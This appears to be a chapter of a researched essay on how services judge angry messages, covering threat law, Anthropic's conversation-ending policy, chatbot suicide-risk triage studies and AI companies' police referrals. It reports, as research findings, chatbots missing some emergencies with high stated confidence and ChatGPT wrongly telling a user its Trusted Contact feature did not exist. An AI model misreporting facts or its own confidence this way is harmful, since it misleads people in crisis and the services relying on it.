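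O'Donovan also had to consider whether "likely" in the test means a real chance, which might be one in five, or a probability, which is more than one in two. Another issue was whether the test limits the evidence a decision-maker may use. An ordinary person who comes across a post does not know what its author wrote last year, but an AI moderator could quickly look it up, so a service that adopts this test has to decide whether to allow that.

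Suppose the tenant and her landlord are Australian. She wrote to other renters and did not name him, so an ordinary person would probably not conclude that she meant to do him serious harm, and her post would be cleared at the first step even if the landlord found it menacing. If she tagged him in it every night for a month, an ordinary person probably would conclude that she meant him serious harm.

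Under Counterman, American prosecutors have to prove what the speaker was actually aware of, but the Australian regulator only has to show what an ordinary person would conclude about the speaker's intentions. Someone who meant no harm but wrote very clumsily could therefore fail the Australian test but not the American one. That is tolerable when the result is a removed post, but much harder to accept when it is a prison sentence.

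This test suits a serious order from a regulator better than a forum's everyday rules, because a forum that waited for signs of intended serious harm would leave up a lot of abuse that drives people away. The test's first step is still worth copying for suspensions, because it lets moderators assess intention without having to know what a user was actually thinking.

### Whether users trust the decision

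The wording of an angry comment also affects whether people trust an AI to judge it. Marie Ozanne and colleagues at Cornell University tested this in *Shall AI Moderators Be Made Visible?* (2022). Participants spent two days on a realistic imitation of a social media site, where they saw moderated comments. Some comments were plainly harsh and others ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to an automated system or to other users, or gave no source.

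Participants trusted the decision less, and thought the system less accountable, when the moderator was an AI than when it was other users. The difference was larger for ambiguous comments. In Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, Ozanne says that when there is doubt, people seem to question an AI more than a human or an unknown moderator. But participants did not rate the AI's moderation as less fair or objective.

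The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now talk to a chatbot every day may feel differently. It also measured trust, not accuracy, so it cannot show that the human decisions deserved more trust. A forum could raise trust by hiding that an AI had made the decision, but that would be a bad reason to hide it. For a post as ambiguous as the tenant's, it is more honest to have a person make the final decision and to tell the tenant so. The researchers suggest studying systems in which machines handle the volume and people deal with subtleties of language.

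### When the user is angry at the chatbot

The tenant may also lose her temper with the AI. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells her that a landlord may keep any deposit he likes, and she spends ten messages calling it useless and worse. Nobody else reads the messages and nobody is in danger, so none of the reasons given so far for acting on an angry message applies. Anthropic has offered another reason, that the model itself might be harmed.

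Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" since 12 November 2026. The company announced the change on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company says the ban is only for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The ban does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, or research that tests the model. The tenant's ten messages are the kind of frustration the company says it will tolerate.

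The main sanction is ending the chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes how this worked when the company introduced it for two models in August 2025. Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic tells Claude not to end the chat if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can start another immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending a chat doesn't affect the account's other conversations.

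That makes it one of the mildest penalties any service imposes. It is less clear whether Anthropic will go further. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) notes that the clause does not mention bans, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) says the company has not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. But the policy's general terms already allow Anthropic to limit, suspend or terminate access for a suspected violation of any clause.

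### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, now or in the future. It presents letting Claude leave distressing conversations as an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what the company called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

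This is weak evidence that insults hurt Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so it would probably avoid them whether or not it felt anything. The behaviour also appeared mainly when users kept up harmful requests or abuse after repeated refusals, and the examples Anthropic gives are requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism. The tests are therefore better evidence of how Claude responds to repeated harmful requests than of how it responds to repeated insults.

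Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly denied that AI could be conscious. Goa also points out that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cases really are extreme.

Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, objects to the priorities of technology companies, complaining that they protect a chatbot while women, LGBTQ+ people and racial minorities face death threats on their platforms. This is a fair complaint about the industry, but it applies less to Anthropic, which does not run a social network. The list that contains the new clause also forbids using Claude to bully, humiliate or harass people.

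The rule for weighing the harms of each error helps show how much depends on the first objection. Let the harm of wrongly ending a chat be 1, and suppose that sitting through real abuse would do a conscious Claude 10 units of harm. Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15% in 2025, according to Goa. On that estimate, staying in an abusive chat has an expected harm of 1.5, so Claude should end the chat if the chance of real abuse is above 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If the chance of consciousness is 1%, the expected harm falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 91%. If the chance is zero, Claude should never end a chat for its own sake.

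The same calculation makes account bans harder to defend. If closing an account prevented ten times as much abuse as ending a chat but harmed an innocent user 100 times as much, the threshold at a 15% chance that the model is conscious would be 100/(100 + 15), or about 87%. These estimates of harm are invented, and a conscious model might still be indifferent to insults. But the calculation supports Anthropic's choice of a light sanction, and suggests that the company should be very sure of the facts before it imposes a heavier one.

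### How long is sustained, and needless by whose view

Anthropic has not said exactly when rudeness becomes a violation, so each word in the clause works as a threshold without a number.

"Sustained" could refer to the number of messages, the time they take, or a habit across many chats. A user who sends thirty insults in five minutes may be having one bad moment, while someone who carefully humiliates the AI every evening for a month may be doing it for fun. Claude's last-resort rule supplies a rough measure for a single chat, since it counts failed attempts to change the subject rather than minutes or swear words. This is sensible because it gives the user several warnings, but it doesn't cover someone who starts a new chat each evening. To detect that pattern, Anthropic would have to compare conversations over weeks, which would mean keeping a record of how its users behave when they are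 upset.

"Needless" is harder to judge, because an angry person nearly always gets something out of being angry. The tenant might say that swearing at a chatbot stopped her from ringing her landlord at two in the morning. If her own view settles the matter, hardly any abuse is needless, and if Claude's view does, the target of the abuse is also its judge. Anthropic's phrase "no discernible purpose" suggests asking whether a reasonable outsider reading the chat could see a purpose in the abuse. That is fairer than relying on either the user's view or Claude's, though it favours people who explain themselves. A researcher testing how Claude responds to cruelty cannot announce the test without spoiling it, and a man rehearsing what he would like to say to his violent father may not want to tell a chatbot about him.

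The "abusive or cruel" part of the standard is strange because it lacks the usual reference person. When a colleague's letters frightened Kerry Ellison, the court could imagine a reasonable woman receiving them. Nobody knows what a reasonable recipient would feel in Claude's place, or whether it would feel anything. Moderators will probably imagine a human recipient instead, but answering the same question 200 times would wear a human down, while it is routine for a chatbot. It is safer to judge what the user did, for example whether he kept degrading the model after several warnings and asked it for nothing else.

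The words "toward our models" protect the tenant when she rages about her landlord, because Claude is only her audience. They give less protection to someone in despair who lashes out at the chatbot because no one else is awake. For an hour, his messages may look just like sustained and needless abuse. Anthropic's instruction to keep talking to people at imminent risk should stop Claude from ending the conversation, but only if Claude recognises that he is in danger while he is insulting it.

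## Applying the standard in suicide-risk triage and police referral

When a message shows strong emotion, a service has to judge whether the sender is in danger and whether they are a threat to others. A message typed in capitals late at night can raise either concern. But the two concerns require different evidence and involve different people, such as a relative when the sender is in danger and the police when they may harm someone else.

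Blame is irrelevant to whether a user is at risk of suicide. Suppose one man wants to die because his wife has left him, and another because his football team has gone down a division. Jurors would find the second man's despair much harder to understand, but he may be in just as much danger. A chatbot that compared him with an ordinary supporter would deny him help because his feelings were unusual. A service should not hold a suicidal user to a reasonable-person test. If anything, despair far out of proportion to its apparent cause is a reason to find out what else is wrong.

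The reasonableness test does make sense for whoever responds to a user who may be suicidal. The response is reasonable if a competent clinician who knew only what the service knows would do the same, whether that means giving him a helpline number, asking him directly about suicide, or calling an ambulance. When a user may hurt someone else, the test likewise applies to the reviewer's belief that the user is dangerous. Whether the user has good reason to be angry matters less, since a badly cheated tenant can still be a danger to her landlord.

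Responding to a user's suicide risk may not protect other people. On 29 July 2026, a Claude user wrote in capitals that they were taking explosives to Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon and were not in crisis. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records reviewed by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The helpline was worth offering because some people who plan attacks are also suicidal, as the Tumbler Ridge killer may have been, but it did nothing to protect anyone who might have been in the building. Anthropic contacted the police the next day.

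### A contact chosen in advance

One of the gentlest ways to involve someone else is to let the user choose that person beforehand. ChatGPT has offered this since May 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature. It works in five steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it.
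3. If automated monitoring suggests that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

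The third step protects users more than it first seems to. According to the company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to these reviewers only if the user has received the notice, so the user knows beforehand that a stranger may read the chat. The disadvantage is that the notice also gives someone determined to avoid interference time to stop typing.

Nobody in this process has to decide whether the user's despair is justified. A mistake usually does little harm, since it leads only to an unnecessary call from a friend. It could do much more harm if the contact is a partner who has since become violent, so users need to keep their choice up to date, which they can do at any time. The feature does not cover threats to other people, and OpenAI stresses that it is not an emergency service.

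ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature helps only people who have set it up, and many may not know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that Rhitu Chatterjee, a reporter who uses ChatGPT, had never received an alert about it, and neither had her editor or several other users. When a colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account, the app asked her to pick a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. Lim asked the chatbot about the feature, and it suggested she was thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted.

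OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is a poor time to begin setting it up, because another person must then accept an invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer that OpenAI offer it to all users before any emergency. People in the peer support groups that the psychologist Ursula Whiteside helps run had asked for a similar feature that they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubts that it will reach people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe that they are a burden, and a chatbot's suggestion may not overcome that belief.

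OpenAI told NPR that there was "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Demand could be very large. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). Reviewing one conversation from each person would mean reading more than 7,000 an hour. A service of that size has to leave most of these conversations to the chatbot, which makes the quality of its judgment very important.

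### How chatbots and clinicians grade risk

Triage means sorting people by urgency to decide who gets help first and what kind of help they get. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots do this. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk, and a language model wrote a case for each combination at each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. Each chatbot read a message based on each case and chose a level.

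The chatbots recognised most emergencies, but in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%) they chose a less urgent level, always the 24-to-48-hour one. This estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%) because every chatbot received the same cases. When giving their reasons, the chatbots often said that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but they chose a slower response because the message showed no active suicidal intent, current violence or other classic sign of an emergency. People whose distress is quiet are most likely to suffer from this error, just as a rule that looks for a named target will miss a killer who never names one.

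The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. For people who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time, and every mistake was to send them sooner. This is fairly harmless as advice to a worried person, but a service that used the same grades to decide when to send the police would frighten a lot of people who needed an appointment.

The chatbots' stated confidence was no help in finding the mistakes. It was high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

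Clinicians did not agree on a single standard either. When 50 of them graded the same cases, two clinicians chose the same level for a case 63.1% of the time on average. At least three-quarters of the raters agreed on 62 of the 112 cases. They split on 48 others, mostly between two neighbouring levels. Asking what a competent clinician would do therefore often gives two acceptable answers, and a service should not count a chatbot as wrong for choosing either. On cases that at least 75% of clinicians considered emergencies, the chatbots still chose a lower level 8.1% of the time.

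These messages were also easier than real ones because they typically ran to more than 500 words and contained every fact needed to choose a level. The tenant wrote only a few lines. With a message like hers, the chatbot's first task is to ask a good question, which this experiment did not test.

Part of the difficulty seems to lie in how services define the levels. Krishnan and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's moderation system overuses the most severe level, also gave language models a psychiatrist's written description of each level. The descriptions distinguished, for example, between wishing not to exist and having access to a method. This approach scored 0.562, compared with 0.395 for the best moderation system, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms at all four levels. Extra training did not improve on this result. When three psychiatrists used the same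 descriptions to rate a small sample of 20 posts, their ratings of any post never differed by more than one level.

The distinctions also matter legally. Krishnan and colleagues note that a California law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to measure suicidal thinking with evidence-based methods and to refer anyone who reveals such thoughts to a crisis service.

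The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covered studies that mostly tested older models. It found that chatbots graded risk adequately at the extremes but failed systematically in between. An early version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt, while the later GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran in one study, however acute the case. Because the direction of the error changed from one model to another, a service has to test the model it uses and retest it after each update.

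Wording can also shift the result. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models with physicians on general medical triage, found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. An obvious check in the tenant's case is to remove the capitals and see whether her grade changes.

Models are also worth comparing with people other than clinicians. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* built its cases from people's own experiences and used the severity ratings those people gave. Ratings from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, agreed substantially with these, but suicidality was harder for the models to judge than partner violence or substance misuse. The person's own view is valuable here because nobody has to decide whether it was reasonable.

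An AI can grade a user's risk correctly and still reply badly. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees helped assess an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which goes against good clinical practice and could feel like rejection. Judd tested only this model but suggests that others may do the same.

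Some researchers use a second model to check replies at scale. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o and clinicians both rated a chatbot's replies. In 4.5% of 1,350 pairs of ratings, only the clinician rated the potential for harm as high, and in 3.9% only GPT-4o did. Unlike the triage chatbots, GPT-4o did not strongly tend to rate harm higher or lower than clinicians did.

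### The threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case

For violence against others, the best-documented threshold for police referral is the one OpenAI's reviewers applied to the future Tumbler Ridge killer. When they banned the account in June 2025, they did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, gave this explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting.

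The word "imminent" in the rule probably mattered a good deal. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly in June and still missed a future killer. In Angélique Lavallee's case, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that waiting for an imminent attack can be unreasonable. But Lavallee knew what Kevin Rust's threats meant because she had lived with him for years. A reviewer reading a stranger's chats has no comparable knowledge, so acting early is harder to justify.

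OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria and no longer requires a stated target, means and time. It says it would refer the account today. O'Leary wrote that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had helped refine the criteria.

According to the letter, the work with experts dates to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had already banned. The company later agreed to review them, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A company that changes its threshold should routinely review its old decisions, since they include the people whom the old threshold missed.

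OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is harder to assess, because the company made it after learning what the user had done. A fairer test would give the June conversations to reviewers who do not recognise them, mixed with similar conversations that were not followed by harm. If the reviewers referred this account and few of the others, the new criteria would be a clear improvement. If they referred nearly all of them, OpenAI would only have become more willing to call the police.

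The ban also had less effect than it appeared to, because the killer had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Closing an account may stop one conversation, but it can also leave the company knowing less about someone it had reason to worry about. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, periodic reviews of the automated thresholds, and a direct point of contact with the Canadian police.

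How much ChatGPT contributed to the attack is still disputed. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) states as fact that the killer relied heavily on ChatGPT for planning. ASIS International reports that the family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI over the chatbot's role, but the claims in the lawsuit are allegations. O'Leary's letter does not describe what the user wrote.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

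OpenAI reported more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported in October 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

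OpenAI is more exact about other matters. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency data requests from governments and 126,597 reports about child safety for the first half of 2026. The safety report it has promised for early 2027 may include comparable figures on violence.

OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One concerned a Brazilian farmer. The authorities alleged that he had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

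If those dates are right, the arrest was around 20 June, so this referral came before the quarter whose total it was supposed to illustrate. We also can't tell from an arrest whether a referral was correct. This one may have saved a child's life, or a man may have spent nearly eight weeks in custody for things he would never have done. The second story was about cyberstalking in Florida, which is serious but rather different from a plot to kill.

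The lawyer's complaint is worth taking seriously whatever the truth of this case. "I'd do it tonight" means something different when a user is answering a chatbot's question about a scene in a novel than when the user raised the subject. Police who receive only half of the conversation cannot tell which happened.

### A joke, a diary and a refund

More is known about Anthropic's referrals, because police records and news reports describe several of them. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned the account and called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic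 Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives this account, drawing on the Standard's reporting.

The message named a weapon and a victim, so it is easy to see why Anthropic reported it, but the way it did so is harder to understand. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them transcripts of the chats, so the officers could not compare that conclusion with what he had written. The employee who spoke to the police also did not seem very alarmed. Focal News reports that he was not worried for his own safety and wanted the incident documented.

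The case of the Florida woman who said she used AI as a diary came six weeks later. She allegedly threatened the sheriff's office at 5:10 on a Saturday morning and mentioned the new gun a little after one the next night. The second-degree felony charge does not establish that she meant the threat, and her explanation is also untested. Even if her explanation is true, it does not prove she was harmless, because people can write real plans in diaries. But it would weaken the claim that she knew her words might frighten someone, which prosecutors must show after Counterman's case. A service that reports her can justify doing so only by what she might have gone on to do.

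Police records show that Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices at least nine times in 2026, and that five of the threats came from chats with Claude or customer support. In all five cases, the company gave the police details such as names, email addresses and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. In the case of the capitals and the explosives, the analyst who spoke to the police used hindsight in the user's favour, judging the threat not credible because no attack had occurred.

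The case most like the tenant's began in June over a refund. A man in Oklahoma who had spent more than $1,000 on credits could not reach a human support agent, and he wrote in the support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. The security employee handling the case found a criminal record involving violence and thought the threat was credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man kept his account and later said the company "did what it was supposed to do".

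His case shows that not everyone whom a service reports will feel wronged. But it also shows how a company can come to judge its own dispute. Anthropic held the money, provided the support that he could not get past, received the threat and decided how credible it was. Its staff were entitled to protect themselves, as anyone is, but an outside reviewer should look at such cases afterwards because the company is judging a dispute in which it is involved.

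Referrals also cross borders. In December 2026, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reported that Anthropic had told the FBI about a South Korean user's threat against its headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials. That finding makes an attack less likely but does not prove the visit was a mistake.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that fall below it. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent about the joke or the diary. In *AI Accomplices?*, which CIGI published on 23 November 2026, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for the chain of decisions that Brinsa finds missing. As Brinsa describes it, they examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say publicly about how they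 approach violent content. That is a good way to find out what users can know before they type, but it cannot show what a company's reviewers actually do. The Anthropic police records suggest that practice can differ from what users can know, since reviewers can refer a user while colleagues doubt the threat.

### How low the threshold for referral should be

The argument for a lower threshold is that chatbots can detect signs of violence that nobody else sees. A user may describe an attack to ChatGPT months before telling a friend or buying a weapon, so a rule that requires a date and a target may trigger a referral too late. Public pressure also favors a lower threshold. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to demand stronger safeguards against the use of chatbots to plan gun violence, as AsiaOne's *US prosecutors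 want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported. However, stronger safeguards don't have to involve more calls to the police, since a chatbot can also refuse to help with a plan.

The first argument for a higher threshold is about competence. CIGI's article warned that a strict duty to report would turn technology companies into private predictors of violent crime, a role they are poorly equipped for. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* also cautions against putting reporting first, because of privacy and Canadian Charter rights.

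Police referrals can also be deliberately abused. When OpenAI first described its referrals, it said it would consider them for an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Futurism asked how the company would guard against swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes violent threats so that armed police go to the victim's home. A lower threshold for referral makes swatting easier.

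A low threshold for reporting users to the police is worse at a chatbot's scale than it would be for a doctor or a teacher. If one in 10,000 of 800 million weekly users typed something like the tenant's message, and OpenAI reported them all, police forces would hear about 80,000 people a week. They would have to treat most of the reports as routine, including the few that were serious. Some users would also stop confiding in chatbots, which would remove both a chance to calm them down and the warning signs that the argument for a lower threshold depends on.

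Much of the disagreement depends on how often a referral prevents an attack that a milder response would not have, and nobody has published that figure. A lower threshold is easy to defend if one referral in five does so, but if it is one in 5,000, most of the people visited suffer serious harm for very little safety.

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* (the American suicide and crisis line and the emergency number) describes a proposal under which companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to police after human review. Companies could use their discretion about content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and might direct people in crisis to 988. The proposal rejects a general duty to monitor users and would require companies to publish their escalation policy.

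This division is sound, but its test for referral is at least as strict as the one that OpenAI's reviewers found unmet in June 2025, so whether it would have helped in Tumbler Ridge depends on how a company uses its discretion. A second review might have been the most useful step. If a user seems to pose a credible but not imminent threat of violence, a company can set a date to review the case again, check for new accounts, and consult a specialist. This means keeping a worrying conversation on file for longer, so the company should do it only for cases that a human has already found serious, and should delete the record if nothing more happens.

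### The tenant's message under the published criteria

Suppose the tenant types "I could kill my landlord" to ChatGPT. The word "kill" might well trigger an automated flag, the first step in OpenAI's published process. A trained reviewer would then read the message in context. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish people who express anger from those who move towards threats or real-world planning, and its reviewers have to make the same distinction.

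She has probably not broken a rule. OpenAI prohibits using its services for threats and intimidation, but she is telling a chatbot how she feels and has sent the landlord nothing. A reviewer must then decide whether she poses an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The landlord is a real person whom she can probably find, and she has a motive. But she wrote "could" rather than "will", mentioned no weapon, and described no preparation. Under the looser criteria, these gaps do not automatically clear her, but a reviewer still needs some positive sign of danger before escalating the case. With only this message, the reviewer should dismiss the case as low risk.

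Anthropic's terms support the same conclusion for a different reason. They allow disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, so a reviewer could ask whether a milder step would be enough. Here it would, because Claude can ask her whether she means it.

That question is the best response on either service, and it should cover both kinds of danger. The chatbot can say that losing the deposit and being laughed at sounds awful, then ask whether she is thinking of hurting him or hurting herself. A reviewer will probably learn more from her answer than from any further analysis of the capitals.

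| What she types next | Is she in danger? | Is she dangerous? | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I just want my money back" | No sign of it | No sign of it | Help with a letter to the landlord |
| "I can't see the point of going on" | Quite possibly | No new sign | A direct question about suicide, a helpline, and her trusted contact if reviewers see a serious concern |
| "I've got a knife and I'm outside his flat" | Unclear | Very probably | Immediate human review and a call to the police |
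| "After tonight neither of us will have to worry about it" | Quite possibly | Quite possibly | Urgent human review, while the chatbot keeps her talking and offers crisis help |

Her last answer contains no capitals, insults or mention of a weapon, and a system that scored anger would rate it the calmest thing she had written all night.

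## Applying the standard in complaints and disputes

The tenant also has a claim for her deposit, and her anger can affect whether anyone believes her and how much she gets back. The dispute service has to be fair to both her and the landlord. It could make him pay for something he did not do if it treats her anger as proof, or let him keep her money if it holds the anger against her.

AI is already used in several kinds of dispute. In 2024, the Japanese company SoftBank announced software that makes angry callers sound calmer to call-centre staff without changing their words. British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal offers the Solution Explorer, a guided questionnaire that gives people legal information before they file a claim. It follows rules written by experts and does not judge anyone's tone.

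OurFamilyWizard, a messaging app that American courts sometimes order separated parents to use, has a feature called ToneMeter that flags hostile wording before a message is sent. The parent can then edit the message or send it anyway. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the award.

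### How people judge someone who is upset

People tend to believe a victim who shows the distress they expect, which psychologists call the emotional victim effect. A meta-analysis by Nitschke and colleagues combined 20 experiments with 3,128 participants, including police officers, judges and mock jurors. Participants found women who reported a rape more credible when the women seemed distressed than when they seemed composed, with a small to moderate effect. In the University of Queensland's *Emotional rape victims seen more believable* (2019), Nitschke warns that emotional demeanour "is not a reliable indicator of honesty" and adds that it influenced professionals too.

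Rowsell and Colloff (2021), in *Are sad children more believable?*, propose two explanations for why visibly upset victims are believed more. People may expect victims to be upset and grow suspicious when they are not, or visible distress may arouse compassion, which makes people readier to believe. Either way, victims who stay calm are less likely to be believed. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* raises a similar worry about people whose manner differs from what observers expect. The effect may not extend to every complainant. In one experiment, 81 law students found a man who reported an assault no more credible when he showed emotion.

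Anger seems riskier than distress, at least for some people. Arizona State University's *Study shows angry men gain influence and angry women lose influence* describes an experiment by the psychologists Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene. They showed 210 students evidence from the real trial of a man accused of killing his wife. Each student then discussed the verdict online with five simulated jurors who were presented as real people. The researchers had scripted the jurors' comments so that four agreed with the student and one held out.

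*Expressing anger increases male jurors influence but decreases female jurors influence* (The Jury Expert, 2016) describes a study in which students read comments from a holdout juror called either JasonS or AliciaS, who made the same arguments under both names. From the second round on, the comments expressed anger, fear or no emotion. Students became less confident in their own verdict when Jason was angry, but more confident that Alicia was wrong when she used the same angry words. Anger made him seem more credible and her more emotional. Only 7% of the students changed their verdict, so the effect was mainly on their confidence.

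*Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay, 2019) extended the design to race. Participants thought every angry holdout was more emotional, but anger made the holdout less influential only if the name suggested a woman or a Black juror. The study did not replicate the earlier finding that anger raised men's influence.

Lawyers may face the same problem. In *Closing with Emotion*, Salerno, Phalen and Reyes (2018) had three men and three women deliver the same closing statement on video in a neutral or an angry tone. Nearly 700 people watched such videos across the experiments. According to Arizona State University's *Justice not blind to gender bias* (2018), viewers thought the men and women were about equally angry, but anger made them more willing to hire the men and less willing to hire the women.

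Later experiments cast doubt on these results. Hasenour (2025), in *Gendered Associations*, repeated the jury experiment twice using the same murder case, with 326 and then 531 people. Anger did not affect how much the holdout changed people's confidence, whether the holdout was a man or a woman. In the second experiment, people rated the woman as slightly less influential (2.64 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), although she had influenced them just as much. Hasenour suggests that attitudes may have shifted after the #MeToo movement, especially about a case of alleged domestic violence, but the experiments cannot establish that. The samples also differed, since the 2015 participants were students and Hasenour's were recruited online.

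A service therefore can't assume that anger will hurt every woman who complains, but it has good reason to check by trying the tenant's message under a man's name.

### What a model might learn from these judgments

A model trained on past complaint decisions can inherit caseworkers' habits, much as moderation filters inherited their raters'. If caseworkers believed people who sounded hurt and doubted people who sounded furious, the model may reproduce that pattern. A name, a dialect or a run of capitals gives it much of the same information as a face. Researchers who use a language model to label the emotions in a dispute may introduce further assumptions. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) uses models in this way with participants based in America, and warns that an overly Western reading of emotion could worsen disputes between people of different cultures.

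One well-known experiment suggests that models may not copy human sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which was based on a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). There were four versions of the case, because the materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

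GPT-4o followed precedent and was unaffected by the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, whereas the human judges were influenced by the portrayal and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model decide more like the judges. Its decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment, so giving precedent more weight than sympathy for the defendant is not unique to AI. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner described the contrast as one between formalist judges, who apply rules strictly, and realist judges, who also respond to fairness or sympathy. The defendant's attributes influenced the human judges only at the margins, though.

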